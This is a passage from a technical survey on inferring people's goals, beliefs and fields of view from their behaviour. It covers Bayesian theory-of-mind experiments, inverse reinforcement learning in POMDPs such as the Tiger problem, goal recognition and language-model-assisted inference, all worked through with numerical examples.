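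Suppose the student walks past the Korean truck, goes round the building, sees the Lebanese truck and comes back to eat at the Korean one. The following example uses invented figures to calculate what an observer would infer. The student's favourite truck is worth 6 points to him, his second choice 3 and his last choice 0. The walk round the building subtracts 1 point each way, and β = 2. He has one of six possible rankings of the trucks and one of three possible starting beliefs about the far spot. Each belief gives 80% to one answer (Lebanese, Mexican or empty) and 10% to each of the others. The observer considers all 18 combinations equally likely.

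One of these combinations is a student who likes Mexican food best and Korean food second, and who expects the Mexican truck. Eating at the Korean truck immediately is worth 3 to him. If he goes to look, he gets 6 if the Mexican truck is there, and otherwise walks back for a Korean lunch that is now worth 2. Going to look is therefore worth 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 2 − 1 = 4.2, and he does it with 92% probability. When he sees the Lebanese truck, turning back is worth 2 and staying is worth 0, so he turns back with 98% probability. The whole path has a probability of 90%. A student with the same tastes who expected an empty spot would go to look only 4% of the time.

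Repeating this for all 18 combinations and adding up the results for each favourite gives the middle columns of the table. The last two columns are for an observer that assumes full observability, i.e. that the student knew all along which truck was in the far spot.

| Favourite truck | At the start | With beliefs: he walks past the Korean truck | With beliefs: he turns back | Full sight: he walks past the Korean truck | Full sight: he turns back |
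|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 33% | 2% | 10% | 1% | 66% |
| Lebanese | 33% | 49% | under 1% | 66% | 1% |
| Mexican | 33% | 49% | 90% | 33% | 33% |

Walking past the Korean truck suggests that he wants one of the others, and turning away from the Lebanese truck leaves the Mexican one. The observer that models beliefs also assigns 86% probability to his having expected the Mexican truck when he set out. The full-sight observer first infers that he probably wants Lebanese food, then reverses that inference. It can explain the detour only as a slip, and its probability for the Mexican truck never changes.

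Human observers give the belief-based answer. In the study by Baker and colleagues, people judged that the student liked Mexican food best and Lebanese food least, and that he had probably expected to find the Mexican truck, which did not come to campus that day. A method that treats only the things in the scene as possible goals could not have inferred that he wanted Mexican food.

### How closely the model matches human observers

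In Experiment 1, participants from MIT watched short animations of scenes like this one. The scenes varied in the shape of the building, the student's starting point and path, and whether there was a second truck. After each animation, participants rated how much the student liked each truck and what he had believed about the far spot before he set out. Baker and colleagues analysed the ratings of 16 people for 73 scenes, leaving out five others in which no belief or desire could explain the path.

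Experiment 2 reversed the problem by showing 176 people recruited online the student's path but not the food carts, and asking them to work out where the carts were. An Afghani, a Burmese and a Colombian cart stood in the north, west and east spots in an unknown order. Participants knew that the student liked Afghani food best and Colombian food least, that the Colombian cart was always open, and that each of the other two might be closed. This gives 24 possible worlds, from six arrangements of the carts times four combinations of open and closed. For each of 19 paths, participants rated how likely each arrangement was.

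On one path, the student sees the north cart, goes to look at the west cart and comes back to eat at the north one. The north cart is not Afghani, or he would have eaten there at once. If it were Colombian, a cart he liked better would still be out of sight in the east, and he would have gone to check. It must be Burmese, and he stopped searching because he found the Afghani cart in the west closed. Most participants chose this arrangement, and the model also gave it the highest probability. The participants and the model were both less certain about the longest path, on which the student looks north, west and east, then returns to the west. He may have settled for Burmese food after finding the Afghani cart closed, or for Colombian food after finding both other carts closed.

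The researchers compared their model with three simpler ones. The true-belief model assumes full observability. The no-cost model does not penalize the student for walking. The motion heuristic leaves out beliefs and desires, and converts features such as movement towards a truck directly into ratings, using weights fitted to people's answers. The table gives each model's correlation with the average human rating on scenes the researchers held out when fitting the model.

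| Model | Experiment 1: desires | Experiment 1: beliefs | Experiment 2: cart positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian theory of mind | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| True belief | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| No cost | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Motion heuristic | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The true-belief row shows how much worse the model matches people's judgements when it assumes full observability. It still matches their judgements of desire fairly well, since people often walk towards what they want. But it cannot represent a mistaken belief, and its correlation with people's judgements of belief is about zero.

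The motion heuristic, however, matched the full model on beliefs. Someone who walks towards a hidden spot probably expects to find something there, and a simple rule can capture this without modelling planning or line of sight. Experiment 1 therefore doesn't establish that people judge beliefs by reasoning about what others can see. Baker and colleagues reply that the heuristic did worst of all on desires, that its predictions fell into two clusters with little variation within each, and that it needed new weights for each experiment, 10 for the first and 48 for the second. Experiment 2 is better evidence for the full model, although the uncertainty about the simpler models is still large. The heuristic's 95% confidence interval runs from 0.10 to 0.83 and the true-belief model's from 0.24 to 0.83, while the full model's runs from 0.86 to 0.94.

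The correlation of 0.91 for desires also mostly reflects differences between types of scene. The 73 scenes fall into seven types, such as "goes to look and comes back". Within a type, only the geometry varies, and the model's predictions were almost unrelated to people's ratings of desire (a partial correlation of 0.07, with an interval that includes zero). Those ratings hardly varied within a type, so there was little to predict. For beliefs, the partial correlation was 0.28, which is small but clearly above zero. When judging beliefs, people took some account of details such as how far the student had to walk before he could see the far spot.

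The 2011 paper also tests a model, absent from the later paper, in which the student has beliefs but never updates them based on what he sees. This model's correlation with people's ratings was 0.61 for desires and 0.39 for beliefs, compared with 0.90 and 0.76 for the full model. This is the most direct evidence that the link from percept to belief matters. However, the 2011 study is probably not an independent replication of the later paper's Experiment 1, because both papers describe 78 scenes and 17 MIT participants, 6 women and 11 men, one of whom misunderstood the instructions.

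Two features of these experiments limit what a learner can take from them. In Experiment 1, the display marked the student's isovist at every step, so participants did not have to work out how far he could see. The model is likewise given the line-of-sight rule. The participants and the model therefore infer percepts from known limits of sight, rather than inferring those limits.

The other feature is that Experiment 1, like the study by Evans and colleagues, could test only agreement with human guesses, because the students were cartoons. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that people may assume others are more rational than they really are. They suggest that this assumption is fairly safe for someone walking to lunch, but less safe for the kinds of choices in which behavioural economists have found people to be irrational.

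### Keeping up with a moving person

The amount of computation grows quickly. In 2011, Baker and colleagues allowed seven possible values for each of three trucks, which makes 343 reward functions, and they approximately solved a POMDP for each one. A fourth truck would have raised the number to 2,401.

A *particle filter* reduces the work by tracking a limited number of hypotheses, called particles, and adjusting their weights after each action. The 18 combinations in the food-truck calculation behave like particles. They start with equal weights, and each action multiplies a particle's weight by the probability of that action under that particle's hypothesis. After the student turns back, one particle holds 83% of the total weight. The effective number of particles, usually measured as 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights, is then about 1.4. At this point a filter *resamples* by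 dropping light particles and copying heavy ones, so that it uses its computing time on explanations that are still plausible.

*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) used this approach to infer the goals of people who plan badly. In its algorithm, Sequential Inverse Plan Search, each particle holds a goal and a partial plan. The modelled person searches ahead for a limited time, follows the best plan found so far, and searches again when the plan runs out or something unexpected happens. The observer can therefore plan in short stretches too, extending a particle's plan only when the person's actions have caught up with it. The full algorithm can also bring back a goal it discarded too early by proposing goals close to the person's current position.

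One test used a maze in which a player needs keys to open the doors in front of three gems. Three-quarters of the way through a path, the algorithm picked the right gem 74% of the time and took an average of 0.86 seconds of computing per step. A standard Bayesian IRL method took 154 seconds per step and did no better than chance. In a small taxi world where Bayesian IRL could finish its calculations, it was 92% accurate by the same stage, compared with 67% for the algorithm. The algorithm's inferences had a correlation of 0.89 with the judgements of eight pilot participants, compared with 0.51 for a version of Bayesian IRL that had access to the paths in advance.

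These particles contain no beliefs. The person's plan depends on the true state, so the algorithm assumes full observability. Its "observation noise" term describes errors in the observer's view of the scene. The algorithm also needs a finite list of goals. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) relaxes that requirement by proposing goals based on the scene. For example, when someone building words out of lettered blocks puts an "i" on top of an "n", the method adds "pink" to its candidate goals.

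Letting each particle hold both a goal and a belief brings beliefs back into the model. *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026) does this to study when people think another person is worth watching. In its game, a player crosses a grid to reach a treasure chest. A barrier may block the way, and only one of several wizards has the amulet that opens it. The player doesn't know which wizard has the amulet, but an expert character does. On each turn the player can move and lose 3 points, or watch the expert take one step and lose 1. Approaching a wizard for the amulet loses the player 5 points.

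The model has one particle for each combination of goal and belief that the watched character might have. For particle i, with probability p_i, it simulates the character's future path. This gives the number of steps T_i that the player would have to watch before the path revealed the right wizard or ruled the particle out. It also gives the cost C_i of the player's own journey after that. If watching one step costs c, then

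expected cost of watching = Σ_i p_i (c T_i + C_i)

The player watches if the expected cost of watching is less than that of setting off at once. Suppose setting off now would cost 30 points on average, because the player may try the wrong wizard first. There is a 70% chance that the expert also needs the amulet, in which case four steps of watching would reveal the wizard and leave a journey of 20 points. Otherwise, two steps would show that the expert is going elsewhere, and the journey would still cost 30. The expected cost of watching is therefore 0.7 × 24 + 0.3 × 32 = 26.4 points, which is less than 30, so the player watches. If the chance that the expert needs the amulet were below 25%, the player would do better to set off at once.

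Ying and colleagues recruited 321 people for four experiments and analysed the data of 298. They measured agreement between the model and people with a concordance coefficient, which, unlike a correlation, also penalises a model for predicting the wrong amount of watching. The model scored 0.89, although the researchers had fitted none of its parameters to people's behaviour. Versions without the inference about goals and beliefs, without the comparison of costs, or without both scored 0.21 at most. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind*, the earlier study of this game, gives an example of how closely people tracked the value of watching. On one map, the expert's turn to the right was enough to identify the wizard, and people watched for 2.9 steps on average. When the researchers added two wizards, the turn was no longer enough, and people watched for 7.0 steps.

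The model's main failure is that it underpredicted how much people watched in all four of the 2026 experiments. For instance, people kept glancing at the less useful of two characters. Ying and colleagues suggest that people may be curious, or may not fully trust their own reading of the other character. In the last experiment, one character didn't know where the amulet was, but the researchers labelled that character a novice. So, as in the food-truck studies, participants had to reason about a character's knowledge without having to discover its limits.

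### Language models as part of the calculation

All the models so far need someone to write down the rules of the scene, and most also need a list of possible goals and beliefs. Recent systems use a language model for parts of this work, which can take a description of a scene as input and has already learned something about how people behave.

The planner in *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* keeps the Bayesian structure but asks a language model how probable each action would be for a person with a given goal and belief. A large model knows a lot about the world but is not tuned to this task, and retraining it is expensive. The researchers therefore trained a small model on 1,000 simulated household videos and used it to steer the large one:

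steered probability ∝ large model × (small model after training / small model before training)

Suppose the large model gives a person a 30% chance of opening the cabinet and a 70% chance of opening the fridge. Training has raised the small model's probability for the cabinet from 20% to 60%, a ratio of 3, and lowered its probability for the fridge from 80% to 40%, a ratio of 0.5. Multiplying the large model's probabilities by these ratios gives 0.90 and 0.35, which normalize to a steered probability of 72% for opening the cabinet.

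The researchers tested the planner on MMToM-QA, a set of 600 questions about 134 videos of a person looking for things in an apartment. These questions have right answers, unlike the ratings of cartoon students. The planner got 81.3% right, compared with 76.7% for the best earlier method and 93.0% for people. Most of the gain over the large model alone came on questions about goals. On one of the four kinds of goal question, steering raised the large model's score from 21% to about 76%. General knowledge of households was evidently not enough to predict what a searching person would do next.

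*AutoToM* relies on the language model for much more. Given a story, the language model identifies the states and actions, proposes a few possible values for each hidden variable, and estimates every probability in the chain. One of these is the probability that the person saw a particular thing in a given situation, so the language model's estimate replaces the isovist. The system starts with the fewest variables that could answer the question and adds others if the answer is too uncertain. In one story, a florist sees fresh roses, a monkey damages them without her knowledge, and she starts to arrange them. The question is whether she believes that they are fresh. The system first uses only the state, her percept and her belief, and gives a probability of 0.50. It then adds her action and her goal, which help because someone who wants a beautiful bouquet would not use roses that she knew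 were damaged.

*AutoToM* with GPT-4o was 80.9% accurate across five benchmarks, compared with 63.4% for GPT-4o alone. Versions with hand-specified models did only slightly better, at 82.7%. On MMToM-QA, *AutoToM* scored 75.5%, below the steered planner but without any special training. Always using the whole chain from percept to belief to action worked well on that benchmark, but it generalised poorly to the others and took much more compute.

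The paper lists several failures. The language model sometimes proposes irrelevant hypotheses, its probabilities can be inaccurate when several hypotheses are similar, and the system sometimes leaves out a variable that matters. The last failure is the most serious for learning what people want. If the system leaves out what a person saw and believed, it assumes full observability even though no one chose that assumption. The system's test for a good model may not catch this mistake, because it favors confident answers and models that need little computation. The full-view learner in the canteen would have passed, because it was extremely confident and its model was very simple.

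The probabilities themselves are also open to doubt. *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (2026) reached the conclusion in its title by testing them directly in a small world of containers. The researchers generated all 243 combinations of nine beliefs, three desires and nine states, and recorded the probability GPT-4o gave to a person opening each container. Newer language models may do better, but when a system multiplies such probabilities over many steps, their errors compound.

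Other systems have the language model write programs or predict actions rather than give a probability. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) has it write short Python programs that might describe how a person behaves. A particle filter then weights each program by how well it predicts the person's actions from the accompanying observations. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), a person and a robot look at a construction from different sides. A language model predicts what the person would do under each goal they might have. A second request, which includes the person's view of the construction, has a language model compare those predictions with what the person did. Both systems are given the person's view as data, so a mistake in that view would directly affect the inferred program or goal.

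## Learning the reward when the person's view is known

A learner can find out which food truck a student prefers by testing each of a few hundred possible rewards, but it can't do this for a larger task with a numerical reward. Choi and Kim set out the general problem in 2011. The learner is given the demonstrator's behaviour and every part of a POMDP except the reward, and it must find a reward under which that behaviour is optimal. The known parts include the demonstrator's starting belief and the observation model O, so the learner knows exactly how limited the demonstrator's view is.

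One of the test problems, the classic Tiger problem, is small enough to work through. A man faces two doors, with a tiger behind one and a prize behind the other. Opening the prize door earns 10 points and opening the tiger's door loses 100. He can also listen, which loses him 1 point and gives the tiger's correct location 85% of the time. The game restarts whenever he opens a door, and a point one step later is worth 0.75 of a point now.

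After one growl from the left, he is 85% sure the tiger is there. Opening the right-hand door is then worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. After a second growl from the left, he is 97% sure, and opening it is worth about 6.7. His best policy is to listen until he has heard two more growls from one side than from the other, then open the opposite door.

Suppose a learner knows this policy and both losses but not the value of the prize. When the man is 85% sure, listening again must be worth at least as much to him as opening a door, so the prize is worth at most 31.7 points. When he is 97% sure, opening a door must be worth at least as much as listening again, so the prize is worth at least 5.7 points. Every prize between those limits makes the same policy optimal.

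The limits depend on how well he hears. If the learner wrongly assumed that his hearing was 97% reliable, it would infer that the prize was worth at most 5.8 points, because a man who hears that well would be 97% sure after one growl and would open the door at once for a prize of 10. A learner that assumed full observability would do worse still, because a man who knows where the tiger is has no reason to listen unless he enjoys it.

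### Why this is harder than ordinary IRL

One known difficulty is that many rewards fit the same behaviour, and a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour. The set of rewards that fit is usually called the *feasible set*, as in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025). In Tiger, with both losses fixed, the feasible set is the interval from 5.7 to 31.7.

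Partial observability adds two further problems. A finite MDP has finitely many policies that pick one action for each state, so a learner could in principle compare them all. A POMDP policy picks an action for each belief. Because there are infinitely many beliefs, there are infinitely many policies, and the learner has to compare their values at every belief. Even in Tiger, which has three actions and two percepts, there are 2,187 different three-step plans and more than 600 trillion five-step plans. Researchers call this growth the curse of history (*Deep Belief Markov Models for POMDP Inference*, 2025).

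The other problem is the amount of computation required. Many IRL methods guess a reward, compute the best policy for it, compare that policy with the demonstrator's, and guess again. Computing the best policy for a given reward, called the *forward problem*, is manageable in a small MDP but intractable in general in a POMDP, where the best policy may need an unlimited memory of past percepts. These methods have to solve the forward problem for every guess, and solving it even once may take too much computation.

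### When the learner has the whole policy

Sometimes the demonstrator's policy is written down. Choi and Kim give the example of a spoken dialogue system whose designers wrote its strategy by hand without stating the reward it serves. They represent such a policy as a *finite-state controller*, a set of memory nodes. Each node specifies an action and the next node for every possible percept. The Tiger policy needs five nodes, three for listening (growls even, left ahead by one, right ahead by one) and two for opening the doors.

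The value of being at node n in state s is

V(n, s) = R(s, a) + γ Σ_{s', z} T(s' | s, a) O(z | s', a) V(n', s')

where a is the node's action and n' is the node that percept z leads to. With the controller fixed, these values are linear in R. The requirement that the demonstrator's policy be at least as good as some alternative is therefore a linear inequality, and a linear program can handle thousands of those. What remains is to choose the alternatives.

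Choi and Kim offer three ways to choose them, and illustrate each with a controller that has two nodes, two actions and two percepts.

With *one-step deviations*, the learner changes a node's action and arrows for a single step and then returns to the demonstrator's policy. Each node can have two actions and four arrangements of its two arrows, so there are eight versions per node and 16 in total.

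The *dynamic-programming update* builds each possible new node only once, so there are eight new nodes. A theorem justifies this choice by showing that if a controller is not optimal, the update produces one that is better for at least one belief and no worse for any other.

The *witness theorem* reduces the number of alternatives again. If rearranging arrows can improve on a set of nodes that share an action, then changing a single arrow on one of those nodes also gives an improvement at some belief. With two nodes, two arrows per node and one other possible destination per arrow, there are four such changes to check. For any action that the demonstrator never takes, the learner still has to build every possible node.

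The reduction is largest when there are many percepts, because the first two counts grow exponentially with that number. The table gives the counts for Choi and Kim's five test problems, in which the demonstrators were simulated agents.

| Problem | States | Percepts | One-step deviations | Dynamic-programming update | Witness theorem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 2 | 2 | 375 | 75 | 39 |
| 1d Maze | 4 | 2 | 54 | 18 | 12 |
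| 5×5 Grid World | 25 | 9 | 4,096 | 2,048 | 1,044 |
| Heaven/Hell | 20 | 11 | 4.6 × 10¹⁵ | 2.6 × 10¹⁴ | 3,260 |
| Rock Sample | 129 | 2 | 32,768 | 2,048 | 634 |

In Heaven/Hell, the agent must walk to one of two places without knowing which is heaven, but it can find out by visiting a priest first. Only the witness method could handle this problem, and it took 6.2 seconds. In Rock Sample, a rover with a noisy long-range sensor decides which of three rocks to sample. The witness method took 3.8 seconds on this problem, compared with 78 seconds for one-step deviations.

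All three sets of constraints are necessary but not sufficient, since they cover only beliefs that the demonstrator reaches. Infinitely many rewards also satisfy them. Choi and Kim choose the reward that maximises the total margin by which the demonstrator's policy beats the alternatives, minus a penalty that favours rewards with many zeros.

That preference has odd effects in Tiger, where the method gave listening a reward of zero. Choi and Kim then brought listening back to −1 with a transformation that leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The prize came out at 5.68 points, the bottom of the feasible interval, instead of 10. A man with this reward would be indifferent between opening the door at 97% certainty and listening once more. If his hearing accuracy fell from 85% to 84%, the bottom of the interval would rise to about 6.6, so the learned reward would predict that he listens for longer.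 With the true prize of 10, he would carry on as before.

Choi and Kim judge a learned reward by the behaviour it produces, and the Tiger problem illustrates why. They constructed a reward for it under which listening earns 3.05 points. This constructed reward is numerically closer to the true reward than the learned one is, but its best policy earns only 1.02 points under the true reward, while the demonstrator's policy earns 1.93.

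By this test, the method succeeded on four of the five problems. In Rock Sample, the policy from the learned reward scored 13.42 points less than the demonstrator's 21.11, although both policies were optimal under the learned reward. Even when the method succeeds, the learned reward can misrepresent the goal. In the 5×5 Grid World, the true reward is for reaching a corner, but the learned reward also gives small bonuses for some moves along the way. These bonuses are harmless while the goal stays in that corner, but not if it is moved.

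### When the learner has only recordings

Few demonstrators have a written policy, and people have none. Choi and Kim's other algorithms use recorded trajectories, which must include the demonstrator's percepts as well as their actions. The learner can use both to reconstruct the demonstrator's belief at every step with the usual belief update.

A simulation can record a demonstrator's percepts with no extra effort, but nobody recorded what the woman in the park saw. Where only walls limit a person's view, the learner can use a map to work out what the person saw, as in the food-truck model. If percepts are partly random, because of fog or inattention, the learner knows only how probable each one was. Choi and Kim's algorithms have no step for averaging over unrecorded percepts.

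Given the beliefs, the algorithms treat the reward as a weighted sum of known features, R(s, a) = Σ_i α_i φ_i(s, a), and look for the weights α_i. They average each feature over the demonstrator's belief:

φ_i(b, a) = Σ_s b(s) φ_i(s, a)

The woman at the corner of the wall believed that the near kiosk was open with probability 0.15. She would get one coffee either way, but the expected walk was 0.15 × 20 + 0.85 × 140 = 122 metres if she pressed on and 100 metres if she turned back. Any weights that count walking as a loss therefore explain why she turned back, without assuming that she prefers either kiosk.

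The algorithms start with a guess at the weights and solve the POMDP for the best policy. They then adjust the weights to favour the demonstrator over every policy found so far, and repeat. One algorithm compares the policies' values. The other two compare *feature expectations*, the average discounted total of each feature that a policy collects. Two policies with similar feature expectations have similar values under any weights whose magnitudes sum to at most one, but two policies with similar values under the current guess may have different values under other weights.

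The difference showed in Choi and Kim's experiments, which used 2,000 sampled trajectories per problem. Both feature-based algorithms matched the demonstrator on the four smaller problems. When each state had its own feature, the value-based algorithm earned only 5.70 points in Heaven/Hell, compared with the demonstrator's 8.64. In Rock Sample, all three algorithms came within about a point of the demonstrator's 21.11 when given a compact set of features. With 1,024 features, most of them redundant, the feature-based algorithms earned 17.8 and 19.1 points, while the value-based one earned −26.4 and took more than eight hours.

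Solving the forward problem took an average of 79% of the computing time across these experiments, which is why a task with 129 states counted as large in 2011. Osa and colleagues also say the test problems were simple because the computation was difficult.

### Choosing from a list of goals

The problem is easier if the demonstrator has one of a few known goals. In the same year, Ramírez and Geffner showed in *Goal Recognition over POMDPs* how to find the most probable goal with an ordinary POMDP planner. The planner solves the forward problem once for each goal, so the learner doesn't have to search through numerical rewards. They assume that the demonstrator follows the softmax choice rule over beliefs and that the learner knows everything about the demonstrator's situation except the goal.

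In the paper's example, a man is looking for item A, item B or both, with prior probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Each item is in one of three drawers, and he has a 20% chance of missing an item in a drawer he searches.

| Drawer | Probability that it holds A | Probability that it holds B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.3 |

The learner sees him open drawer 1, then drawer 2, then drawer 1 again. This makes sense if he wants A. After searching both drawers without success, he must have missed A either in drawer 1 (0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12) or in drawer 2 (0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08), so there is a 60% chance that it is in drawer 1. If he wants B, the same two searches leave a 68% chance that it is in drawer 3 and less than a 5% chance that it is in drawer 1. The learner's probabilities are now 0.53 for A, 0.31 for B and 0.16 for both. A learner that assumed he could not miss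 anything would have no good explanation for his return to drawer 1.

The learner in this example does not know what the man saw in each drawer, and it may have missed some of his actions. Ramírez and Geffner deal with both gaps by simulation. For each goal G, the learner simulates m complete searches, drawing the percepts at random from the observation model, and counts the number m_O in which the observed actions O appear in the right order. Then

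P(O | G) ≈ m_O / m

and Bayes' rule does the rest. This is the averaging over unrecorded percepts that Choi and Kim's algorithms lack. It is affordable because the list of goals is short.

Ramírez and Geffner report results for the drawers, an office and a kitchen with 69,120 states and five possible dishes. When the learner was given 30% of the actions, it ranked the true goal first in 77% of the drawer cases, 73% of the kitchen cases and every office case. When it was given 70%, it did so in 93% of the drawer cases, 95% of the kitchen cases and every office case. It ran 10,000 simulations per goal, which took between 25 and 95 seconds per case.

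These results are strong for so little data, but the learner had the exact model that generated the behaviour. Ramírez and Geffner leave to future work cases where the learner's model differs from the demonstrator's. If only the starting belief is uncertain, they suggest listing several possible beliefs and inferring the belief along with the goal.

### When the demonstrator sees more than the learner

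Choi and Kim chose rewards by maximising a margin. Rawat and Rust explain that this approach requires the demonstration to beat every alternative by a fixed amount, although real demonstrations are noisy and sometimes poor. Djeumou, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2021), in *Task-Guided Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Information*, replaced the margin with *causal entropy*, which measures how unpredictable each action is given only what came before it, not how later chance events turned out. The learner looks for a policy that collects the same feature totals as the demonstrator and is otherwise as random as possible. This avoids assumptions that the demonstrations don't support.

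With full observability, this is a convex problem, which means that a solver can't get stuck on a second-best answer. Partial observability removes that guarantee. A policy σ can respond only to percepts, so the expected number of times that it takes action a in state s is

ν(s, a) = μ(s) Σ_z O(z | s) σ(a | z)

where μ(s) is the expected number of visits to s. Both counts are discounted, like rewards. The learner has to find μ and σ together, and their product makes the problem nonconvex. Djeumou and colleagues solve it in small steps. Each step replaces the product with a linear approximation near the current policy, solves the resulting linear program, and recalculates the visits exactly. The algorithm keeps the new policy only if it really is at least as good. This leads to a local optimum, which may not be the best policy overall. To give the policy a memory, they add memory states to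 the POMDP.

The "task guidance" is a rule the designer writes in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order and time. A rule might be "never enter a bad cell" or "do not drive on gravel before reaching the goal". The learned policy must satisfy the rule with at least a given probability, such as 90%.

One test used a small maze in which the learner sensed only the walls next to it. Some demonstrators also had a limited view, while others saw the whole maze. Without a rule or memory, the learned policy earned 57% less reward when the demonstrator saw the whole maze than when its view was limited. The loss fell to 18% with ten memory states and to almost nothing with the rule.

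This is the opposite of the situation in the park, where the learner knows more than the woman does. Suppose two corridors in a maze look the same from inside, and a demonstrator who sees the whole maze turns left in one and right in the other. A learner without a memory has to act the same way in both, even if it knows what the demonstrator wants. *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability* (2025) makes the general point that a student with a partial view usually cannot reproduce the policy of a teacher with full information. Some of the 57% may therefore reflect the learner's inability to act as the demonstrator did, rather than a failure to understand what the demonstrator wanted. The experiment can't separate these two causes because it measured only the reward the learned policy earned.

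The learner can also misread the goal. Djeumou and colleagues' method fits a policy that has only the learner's limited view to the behaviour of a demonstrator who may see everything. A demonstrator who knows that nothing dangerous is behind a corner walks straight past it. A learner that assumes the demonstrator shares its limited view could infer that the demonstrator does not mind danger. The full-view learner in the canteen made the reverse mistake by assuming that the person could see everything.

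The rule's success should also be interpreted cautiously, because the rule gives the learner part of the reward it is supposed to infer. In the maze, entering a bad cell was one of only three features in that reward. In a harder game, where the agent must reach an exit without being detected, the algorithm could not learn the task without a rule.

*Task-Guided IRL in POMDPs that Scales* (Djeumou, Ellis and colleagues, 2023) added an experiment with a simulated ground vehicle in a village. A person steered it to a destination ten times, preferring road to grass and grass to gravel, but often crossing gravel anyway. The learner saw only four grid cells in each direction and identified the terrain correctly 90% of the time. It avoided gravel only when given a rule against it. Such a rule is useful if the designer already knows that gravel is bad, but it can't help find out whether the driver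 minds gravel, because it makes the learner avoid gravel whatever the demonstrations show.

### How large a problem is within reach

Djeumou and colleagues base their claim that their algorithm scales to tens of thousands of states on tests of the forward problem alone. In the largest test, a pursuit game with 36,361 states and 18,383 percepts, their solver found a good policy within the one-hour limit, and SARSOP, a leading POMDP solver, found none. The vehicle simulation, in which the learner inferred a reward, had 944 percepts and 3,350 states, about 26 times as many states as Rock Sample. The researchers did not run Choi and Kim's algorithms for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the progress in learning rewards comes from the new method.

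The new solver can be slower than SARSOP. On a rock-sampling problem with 550 states, it took 12.2 seconds, while SARSOP found a slightly better policy in 0.05 seconds. The new solver's advantage appears as problems become larger or less predictable. In a game of intercepting another player, adding a 10% chance of slipping raised SARSOP's time from 13.7 to 81.2 seconds and the new solver's from 10.3 to 13.2.

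Even with faster planning, both versions of the algorithm still need the transition rule, the observation model, and a record of percepts or beliefs, as Choi and Kim's did.

Some more recent work simplifies the problem. *Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation* (2025) starts from a POMDP but learns from the agent's estimate of its state, because using the full history of percepts would quickly become intractable. This suits a robot whose estimates were recorded. *Towards Intention Recognition for Robotic Assistants Through Online POMDP Planning* (Saborío and Hertzberg, 2024) uses planning during the task to help a robot anticipate what a human worker will do, despite distractions and incomplete observations. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) infers rewards that depend on the order of events,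 but despite the title, its demonstrator acts in an MDP and sees the whole state.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) narrows the task to *stopping problems*, in which someone with a limited view gathers evidence and decides when to stop and commit, as the man in Tiger listens before he opens a door. For this class of POMDPs, its algorithms recover information about the reward without solving a POMDP. They also work without being given the reliability of the person's percepts, which every other reward-learning method described here requires.

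## Estimating the limits of a person's view from how they act

Most methods that learn a reward from someone with a limited view need the observation model in advance. When the person's task is obvious, a learner can instead treat the task as known and estimate how much the person sees. Suppose a woman is crossing a dim station hall to the exit, with a pillar in her path. She clearly wants to reach the exit without walking into anything. She walks straight ahead at 6, 5 and 4 metres from the pillar, and turns aside at 3 metres.

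We can assume that at each of these points she has a 90% chance of turning if she can see the pillar, and a 5% chance of turning for some unrelated reason if she can't. If she can see for 3 metres, this walk has a probability of 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.77. If she can see for 4 metres, she must have ignored a visible pillar once, and the probability drops to 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.08. If she can see for only 2 metres, she must have turned for an unrelated reason, and the probability is 0.04. The best estimate is therefore 3 metres, but this assumes that she usually turns as soon as she sees the pillar, and she would walk the same way if she saw it from the door but likes to turn late.

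### A cone of vision

*Understanding and Imitating Human-Robot Motion with Restricted Visual Fields* (Bhatt, Zhen and colleagues, 2024) applies this kind of reasoning to an agent that sees only what lies inside a cone with range r and angle φ. The agent notices each obstacle in the cone with probability p, which allows for things it misses in plain view, such as a glass door.

The learner has a record of the states and actions but not of the percepts. It scores a candidate view by adding up, at each step t, the probabilities of everything the agent might have noticed:

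log P(actions | r, φ, p) = Σ_t log Σ_z O(z | s_t; r, φ, p) π(a_t | z)

With three obstacles inside the cone, there are eight possible percepts, from noticing none of them to noticing all three.

The policy π in this formula depends only on the present percept, so an agent forgets a pillar when it looks away, and one that misses a glass door gets a new chance to notice it at the next step. Bhatt and colleagues describe the problem as a POMDP, but their calculation doesn't include the agent's beliefs. This keeps the calculation short but is likely to cause errors with real people, who remember what they have just seen. If someone steered round a pillar she was no longer facing, the learner could explain it only by inferring a wider cone of vision or by treating it as chance.

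The learner then looks for the view with the highest score. It can't easily use the score's gradient, because the view affects the percept, which affects the action, and widening the cone by a degree may change nothing until its edge touches another obstacle. Bhatt and colleagues therefore use search methods that require only the score. They estimate the range and angle with the cross-entropy method, which draws a batch of random candidates, scores them, keeps the best and draws the next batch from around those. They estimate p with Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model of the scores so far and uses it to choose the next value to try.

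The search was tested on simulated agents that headed for a goal and veered away from any obstacle they noticed. Each test used 500 trajectories with randomly placed obstacles. The table gives the results for range and angle, with angles converted to degrees.

| True range | Estimated range | True angle | Estimated angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 57.0 | 22.5° | 23.0° |
| 99 | 100.0 | 45.0° | 47.3° |
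| 22 | 23.1 | 30.0° | 30.0° |
| 70 | 71.1 | 15.0° | 15.3° |

In four separate tests, the method estimated detection probabilities of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 as 0.22, 0.44, 0.61 and 0.83. The errors are small, but eleven of the twelve estimates were too high and the other was exact, so the method seems to slightly overestimate how well agents see.

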